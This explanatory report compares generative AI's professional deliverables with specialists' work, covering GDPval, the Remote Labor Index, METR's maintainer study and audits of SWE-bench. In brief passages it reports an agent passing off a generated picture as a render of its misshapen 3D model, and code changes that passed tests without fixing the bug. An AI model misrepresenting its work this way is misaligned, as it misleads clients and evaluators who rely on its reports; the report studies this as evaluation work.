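# How good and reliable generative AI is in professional work, and where specialists still do better

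## What is being compared when AI work is set against a specialist's?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, sound or video on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, programs that have learned the patterns of very large collections of text. At work, people increasingly use these models as agents, which carry out many steps on their own with tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. The finished work an agent produces is called the deliverable, and it may be a change to a program, a treatment plan, a legal brief, a set of accounts or a short film.

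Researchers and AI companies have begun to compare AI's work with that of people trained to do the same work for a living. The headlines often contradict each other. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to two choices that headlines rarely mention: which tasks are tested and which people represent "humans". It also matters how the work is judged, and that an AI can give different answers to the same request.

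### Why the same request gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. If the next word of a contract is "liable" with probability 0.6 and "responsible" with probability 0.3, about six in ten drafts will continue with "liable" and three in ten with "responsible", and the rest of each draft will build on the word drawn.

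Much of this randomness is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and other settings restrict the choice to the likeliest ones, which keeps out bizarre words while leaving some variety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this designed randomness from randomness in the computing system, which persists even after a user turns sampling off. In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero, although the software always picks the most probable token and should therefore give the same answer every time.

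*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, begins its explanation of why a model can answer the same prompt differently with rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order in which a server adds its numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together, and hence on how busy it is. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how such differences early in an answer can lead to a different line of reasoning.

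An image generator's output also depends on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance part of the process, so the same prompt may give a different picture with another seed. People's work varies too. Two lawyers will draft the same clause differently, and so will one lawyer in different weeks. A comparison therefore depends on how much the work varies and who has to deal with the variation.

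### Four questions about quality

Suppose a small firm asks a model for the same supplier contract twenty times. One draft is excellent, sixteen are usable and three are faulty, including one that omits the cap on the firm's liability. How good the model is at contracts depends on how the drafts are used. A lawyer with time to read all twenty can pick out the excellent one. An owner who takes the first draft will probably get a usable one. A firm that generates every contract this way and checks none of them will eventually sign one without the cap.

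The best, typical and worst outputs each matter to different users, but a single score usually describes only the typical one. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test built on programming contests, notes that a model and a human contestant can hold the same rating with quite different mixes of strong and weak results, so the average and spread of their performance are more informative. Averages also don't show how a system fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that always fails on one recognisable kind of task can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, though users can avoid giving the first agent those tasks. Reliability therefore needs its own measures, covering how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs and how bad its failures are.

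An output can be excellent and still not be what the user asked for, so the two need to be judged separately. A scientist who wants a plain diagram of a cell for a slide has no use for a beautiful painting of one. Even if the model can produce the diagram, the scientist may spend an afternoon rewording the request without getting it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability as the ease with which a user can guide a model to a particular goal, and distinguishes it from the range and quality of what the model can generate. Impressive samples are evidence about that range, but they are little evidence that a client with a specific brief will get what they need.

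### Which human?

The human baseline consists of the people in a comparison and the time and tools they have. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. Careful studies also differ considerably in whom they use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a question about people in general but would be useless for one about tax law. The professionals in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had an average of about five years of relevant experience. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited people with an average of fourteen years of experience.

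Years of experience are only a rough guide to how well a person's expertise fits the task. A specialist has training and experience in the exact task, a generalist belongs to the profession but not to that branch of it, and a junior is still learning the work. An AI could match a newly qualified doctor and a family doctor at reading a heart trace and still fall short of a cardiologist. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in the journal *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI with physicians, and in seven of them the physicians came only from primary care, internal medicine or emergency medicine. Those physicians are the right comparison for deciding who should see a patient first, but not for deciding whether AI can replace the consultant to whom they would refer the patient.

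The choice of tasks can favor either the specialist or the AI. *SFBench* (2026), a test of whether scientific claims are feasible, reports that experts are often very accurate within a narrow topic but only moderately accurate outside it, while AI systems could perform more evenly across many topics. For most specialists, most questions on a test that covers a whole field will therefore fall outside their own topic.

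Professionals also usually look things up and consult colleagues. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a test built on published cases so difficult that they often require several specialists in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the physicians in that comparison were generalists without access to search. Such a test shows how AI compares with a doctor cut off from help, but much less about how it compares with a hospital. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet, so that readers can tell whether the human baseline was artificially low.

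Researchers can also deliberately choose a strong human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, recruited people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. It had at least two people attempt each task and kept the best attempt. The resulting baseline is closer to the best work experts can do than to their typical work.

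Giving both sides identical conditions is often fair, but it can favour one side. In two of the medical studies in the *Nature Medicine* list, physicians had to use text chat to interview actors playing patients, a format that was unfamiliar to them but that chatbots normally use.

Specialists' work has usually been revised after an editor marks up the article, a partner sends back the memo, or a reviewer asks for changes to the code, but many tests give the AI only one attempt. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, notes that its models had a single try at each pull request, or proposed change to a project's code, whereas human developers mostly improve theirs in response to feedback. Comparing a first draft with a revised one is likely to understate what the AI could do with an attentive reviewer.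 Revision would not necessarily make the AI's work equal to the specialist's, though, because the reviewer's hours also have to be counted.

### Three ways to judge a deliverable

Software work is usually graded with automatic tests, which run the changed code and check that it behaves as expected. These tests are cheap and fast, and they don't depend on a grader's taste, but they cover only what somebody wrote a check for. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers also checked AI-written changes by hand for other faults, including missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that did not meet the project's standards. Code can pass its tests and still be hard for the next person to maintain. A badly written test can also reject a sound solution that its writer did not think of.

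Most professional work has no such test, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or, very often, another AI model uses to score the deliverable. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of questions about professional workbooks, each criterion is either met or not. The score is the share of criteria met, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all. A model that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would have an average score of 90% and a pass rate of zero, so readers need to know which of the two a rubric result is.

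A rubric's main weakness is that its writer has to foresee the mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two medical answers that get nearly the same score on the same rubric, although one is safe and the other gives a dose a hundred times too high. They explain that rubrics work best where they explicitly check a fact, and less well for errors that nobody anticipated. This is a problem because a specialist is there to catch those errors. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a criterion may also insist on a detail that the task left open, and so mark down a good alternative. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, suggests that weighing, judgment and persuasiveness may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance.

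In a blind preference test, judges see two or more unlabelled deliverables for the same request and say which is better, without using a rubric. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which they prefer the AI's deliverable to the human's. Some reports add ties to the wins, which can turn a minority into a majority, so the definition needs checking each time. Patwardhan and colleagues used judges from the relevant occupation, who took over an hour on average for each comparison, and an expert with that much time can notice things that a rubric leaves out.

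Blinding is hard to achieve, though. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that habits of style, such as frequent em dashes, may have given some models away. Presentation can also sway judges. *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where the public compares chatbot answers, notes that longer and more confident answers may win votes without being better informed, and that some users may not read both answers carefully. Professional training doesn't fully prevent such problems. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between answers and rate each for accuracy and harmlessness, and concluded that preference is a poor stand-in for safety. The models did not all face the same cases, so the study is better evidence about the method than about any particular model.

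Another limit of win rates is that they count every loss equally, whether the AI report lost because its charts were ugly or because following its advice would bankrupt the client.

### High-stakes work

Work is high-stakes when its errors are seriously harmful, hard to reverse or slow to come to light. For example, a wrong drug dose can injure a patient, a deleted database with no backup is hard to recover, and a mistaken figure in a tax return may surface only in an audit years afterwards, when later returns already depend on it. The stakes depend on the task rather than the profession, so a lawyer's notes for an internal meeting are low-stakes, while a designer's label for a medicine bottle is high-stakes.

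For such work, the severity of errors matters as well as their frequency. If an assistant errs in 2% of its tasks and each error costs $500, the expected cost is $10 per task. A rival that errs in only 1% of its tasks, but at $100,000 per error, has an expected cost of $1,000 per task. Rabanser and colleagues likewise calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

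The claim under examination is that specialists still do better than AI where the work must be steered closely and errors have serious consequences. Those two conditions often occur together, but not always. A drug-interaction check needs hardly any steering, yet an error in it can kill, and an advertising film for a fussy client needs close steering even though it may endanger nobody. The claim is also narrower than "experts beat AI", because it would still hold if AI did better than generalists, or than specialists in routine work.

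Opponents hold that the specialist's advantage is small, because much of the apparent gap comes from how people use the models, or temporary, because the models are improving quickly. METR thinks it likely that better prompting and set-up could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. Patwardhan and colleagues already described the best models of 2025 as approaching industry experts in the quality of their deliverables.

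Rabanser and colleagues argue that an AI's worst work need not improve along with its typical work, since a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one dependable within its limits. A newer model's higher average score is therefore not enough to refute the claim that specialists still do better. Stronger evidence would be an AI that matches specialists working in their own branch with their usual tools and colleagues, and whose serious errors are no more frequent or severe than theirs.

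## How often does AI match professionals across many kinds of work?

Two tests compare AI with professionals across many kinds of work, and in autumn 2025 they produced very different scores for OpenAI's model GPT-5. In GDPval, a test by OpenAI, expert judges preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's in 39% of blind comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, a test by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, GPT-5 matched the professional on only 1.7% of projects. Most of the gap is probably due to the different work in the two tests.

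### GDPval: office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval on 25 September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product, which the researchers used as their key economic indicator, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings that are done mostly on a computer. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

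Professionals from those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional made in response, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. At least three reviewers checked every task. Half of the tasks take an expert four hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average to about seven hours.

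The published scores cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. OpenAI ran the models itself. It gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and it used Claude, made by its competitor Anthropic, through Claude's ordinary app so that Claude could create files. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts from the occupation compared each attempt with the unlabelled human deliverable. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than the professional's or equally good. Among OpenAI's models, the share rated better than the professional's rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5.

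The scores varied a good deal by format. Claude did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, where appearance counts, while GPT-5 led on plain text and was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Some of this difference may come from occupation rather than format, because different jobs produce slides and plain text. The best models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks grew longer.

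Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the models did especially well in software development, where judges usually preferred the work of both GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to the human developer's. However, a project's maintainers might not accept code that wins such a comparison. The article finds the models weaker in occupations that depend on building relationships, guessing what a client really wants or making judgement calls. This broad pattern is more reliable than the score for any single occupation, because each occupation had only five graded tasks.

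Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its pages to images and check them before submitting, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. This is decent evidence that part of the specialist's advantage comes from how people use the models, though most of the PowerPoint files still had these errors.

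Many of the losing deliverables were usable. Other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losses and judged about half of them acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In another 23% of ratings, the second expert preferred the AI's version. In the remaining 29% or so, the expert judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% where it was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic losses made up less than 2% of its deliverables, though that would still be a high rate for a hospital. The paper has no matching figure for the professionals, so it doesn't show whether they make such mistakes less often.

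A win rate of 39% also saves an expert little time, because someone has to check every deliverable and redo the ones that fall short. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time an expert needs to review its work, w is the win rate, and H is the time the expert would need to do the whole task alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 and H is 404, so the total is about 360 minutes. That saves 11% of the expert's time, even though GPT-5 by itself works 90 times faster than the expert. With GPT-4o, which had a much lower win rate, checking and redoing took longer than doing the task unaided. The formula could understate the saving because it assumes that the expert starts again after every loss, or overstate it because it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

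These scores are more than a year old. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and at that pace they would have passed 50% during 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the test's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. Other reports use GDPval's tasks for different purposes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. These counts help estimate costs, but they don't show whether either model's work was as good as a professional's.

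### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Most of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are jobs that a client once paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 fields, which had taken over 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, another a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another a floor plan and bathroom design for an apartment.

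Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the freelancer's deliverable. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with these and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They vote on a score, which is 1 if the AI's version does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's or is so much worse that the client would refuse it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well and the client would accept it, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Evaluators must not penalize the AI for a small flaw or minor omission that the freelancer's version shares.

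The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, so they replaced the rubrics with evaluators. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, whereas GDPval's experts took over an hour. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement means less when nearly every deliverable fails, because two evaluators who reject everything will always agree. The follow-up checks are more reassuring. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and when two researchers regraded a random sample of 50 projects, they found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

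The first test covered six agents. Manus, a commercial agent, did best, completing 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus and ChatGPT agent ran as their makers had built them. Sonnet 4.5 operated a virtual desktop with a mouse and keyboard, and the other three worked through typed commands, with extra tools for generating images, speech and video. The prompts included an instruction not to ask questions.

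Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations. One deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these failures would be obvious to any client. Agents produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, and an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The first results therefore measure basic competence more than the finer points of expertise.

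The six agents' few successes were concentrated in certain kinds of work, including sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, logos and advertisements, written reports, collecting data from websites, and code for interactive charts. Agents had particular trouble with architecture, games and websites, where someone has to look at the result or play with it to find the faults. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their own work. They describe the successes without giving a rate for each field, which is sensible because the best agent had only about six.

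### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

Scores rose slowly at first, and by July 2026 the highest was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That update then added three newer models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%. An earlier version of the result was 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. In November 2026, a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for the company's newest model.

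| Published | Model | Automation rate | Agent setup | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own product | Mazeika and colleagues |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | OpenAI's Codex CLI with desktop control and a critic, $50 per project | Center for AI Safety |
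| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Anthropic's Claude Code with the same additions, $50 per project | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | As for Opus 4.8, but $150 per project | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Not in the table | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Not in the table | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | "High effort" setting only | Anthropic |

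Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents also received much more help. In 2025 an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average, and sessions on the virtual desktop ended after an hour by default. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and other work. It also added a second agent as a critic, which opened each deliverable, compared it with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The update reports that this improved the results, but not by how much. The clearest sign of progress in the models themselves is that Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in almost the same setup. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, though mainly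 because the model costs more for the same amount of text.

Human evaluators from Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, graded the July results. Anthropic's table does not name its graders, who may also have come from Scale Labs, and refers readers to a separate document for its methods. Scores can vary greatly depending on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human grades of older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and passed it off as a view of its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and current agents are poor at that.

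The 41.3% is also far higher than the other scores in its table, including the 17.9% for Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor. A jump of that size is possible, since Fable 5 had also roughly doubled the previous best score, but someone who doesn't sell the model should replicate the result. If it is accurate, the best agent now does about two in five of these projects as well as the freelancer did.

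Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard for an employee. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but these required the models to gather context for themselves, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index largely don't.

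### Why the scores were so far apart

The best explanation for the gap in 2025 is the type of work. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, slides, spreadsheets and similar files, which a language model can produce largely by writing text or code. The Remote Labor Index is full of animation, 3D models, building plans, music and games, in 72 file types by 新智元's count. An agent that makes a video has to generate the pictures, keep them consistent, match them to the sound and export a file that opens. It also has to watch the result, which agents were bad at. Even in GDPval, GPT-5 checked how its deliverables looked only 15% of the time until the researchers told it to.

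Mazeika and colleagues also widened the gap through their choice of projects. They left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. That is reasonable for a test that has to stay useful for years, but it means 2.5% is not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI could do. A sample that included copywriting would have given a higher figure.

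Task length probably explains little of the difference between results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, even though the median Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and the median GDPval task takes an expert four. The Center for AI Safety found that success in the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Length did matter within GDPval, perhaps because its longer tasks have more instructions to miss.

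The clarity of the brief probably explains a little more. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, and many requests tell the model where in the files to find the data and how to format the answer. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. Researchers checked that the freelance briefs also contained the necessary facts, but those briefs leave more matters of taste open. For example, a request for five "short, engaging animations" of a pair of earbuds doesn't specify what would make them engaging.

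Acceptance by a client, the standard in the Remote Labor Index, is not necessarily stricter than a win in a comparison, the standard in GDPval. Many of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval were good enough to use, and counting them as successes would have made the gap between the tests even wider. Noise in GDPval's grading could account for part of the gap, however. Its experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and uncertain judging tends to pull a low win rate up towards 50%, because a judge who chose at random would favour the AI in half of all comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the AI needed a majority of three votes and then had to pass an audit.

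### Limits of both tests

Neither test allows a conversation, so no client could ask Fable 5 to redo the clumsy prongs on its engagement ring, for example. But this also helps the AI, which never has to find out what a vague or changeable client wants. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to clients or working in a team, and GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, communication with other people or a company's own software. An AI could score 100% on either test and still be worse than people at the work that test leaves out.

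The Remote Labor Index favors the human side because it includes only projects that freelancers completed successfully, which makes the human success rate 100% by design. Freelancers sometimes deliver late, misread a brief or produce work the client rejects, and those who sold their past work had an incentive to offer good examples. The AI therefore has to match a successful freelance job, which is a higher standard than an average one.

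OpenAI's commercial interest is a reasonable concern about GDPval, because the company sells models and also chose the occupations, hired the experts and used its own models to help screen the tasks. However, a competitor's model ranked first, and OpenAI published the requests and files for the 220 graded tasks so that others could repeat the test. Developers can now train on those tasks, deliberately or not, so later scores may be too high. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason.

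Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also criticize the choice of occupations. They call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. They are promoting a competing test, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. Their objection makes sense if the aim is to learn where the strongest models will matter most, but it is much weaker against a comparison of AI and people across ordinary office work.

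Both tests also cover little of the work where a mistake could ruin someone. The Remote Labor Index excludes most legal work to protect private information, and a client who gets a poor logo or floor plan usually loses only some money and a few days. GDPval includes nursing and law, but it has only five graded tasks per occupation, so it would easily miss an error that happens once in a hundred cases.

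## Would software maintainers accept code written by AI?

Software developers usually propose code for a shared project in a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add, change or delete. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposal and merges it into the main version, asks for changes or turns it down. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the proposal often comes from a stranger.

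Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of automatic tests. A test for a calendar program might check that the day after 28 February 2024 is 29 February. If a change breaks something that a test covers, the developer finds out at once. But a pull request could pass every test while copying the same twenty lines into four files. Anyone who later fixes a bug in those lines would have to find all four copies. That person may well be the maintainer, who therefore has good reason to refuse the pull request even though the code works.

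SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for AI coding, scores code by tests alone. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. For each problem, the model gets the project's code as it stood before a fix, along with the issue, a user's or developer's report of the bug. The model never sees the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. It solves a problem only if its change makes certain failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before. A score of 60% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer could hand six in ten bug reports to the model.

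### METR's study of merge decisions

METR's merge study of March 2026 checked that interpretation with four active maintainers. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a tool for writing tests). They reviewed 296 AI pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good code.

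The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, the site they normally use, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each submission. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. This made the review more lenient on AI-written code than a normal review would be.

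For a human baseline, METR had the same maintainers review 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Still, reviewers who reject about a third of the code that their projects once accepted will also reject some good AI code.

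METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning they accept its work half as often as the human work. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before it. The five models had passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts at these problems, so a 24-point drop removes over two-fifths of their apparent successes.

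The maintainers objected for three main reasons. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two problems are more worrying because the changes had passed tests meant to catch them.

The faults became milder in later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 turned many attempts that would previously have failed the tests into changes whose worst fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in this respect. A maintainer can usually deal with poor style in a comment or two, but a fix that doesn't work may have to be redone from scratch.

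METR also found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

The study has other limits, most of which METR points out. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, while the human changes had already been through review. The problems were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The results are good evidence that test scores greatly overstated how much of that generation's code was ready to merge, but they provide little information about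 the best models of late 2026.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

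At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a fix to pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One such problem came from a pull request that had fixed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

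The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of these, its written reasoning referred to a setting that appeared in a later version of the software but not in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's identification code alone. Because flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, a rise of a few points no longer showed that a model had become better at programming.

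In light of OpenAI's audit, the real gap between tests and maintainers may be somewhat smaller than METR's 24 points. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would refuse, partly because its maintainers found a change the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of the 27 issues they checked. The audit suggests that such mistakes are more common than that on hard problems, though it deliberately examined problems that models kept failing, where bad tests would be concentrated. This doesn't affect METR's most direct evidence, that maintainers refused many changes that had passed the tests.

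OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many had overly strict tests, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Both benchmarks took their tasks from old pull requests, whose tests were written to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. OpenAI called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers.

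### How FrontierCode grades a pull request

In June 2026, the company Cognition released FrontierCode, an attempt at such a benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The requests are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to work out the missing details from the existing code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would.

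In FrontierCode, the maintainer who writes a task also writes its grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and others cover lesser matters such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points. If an agent passes all the blockers on six tasks out of ten and earns 80% of the points on each of those six, its pass rate is 60% but its score is 48%. A FrontierCode score is therefore never higher than the pass rate, and is usually lower.

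Ordinary tests check whether the solution works, and the project's own tools check whether it builds and follows the formatting rules. A language model judges matters of style against the maintainer's written criteria. Three further checks are less common:

- **Scope.** The grader limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, because a maintainer who asked for a small fix doesn't want to review a rewrite. Sometimes a language model also checks that the edits stay within one part of a file.
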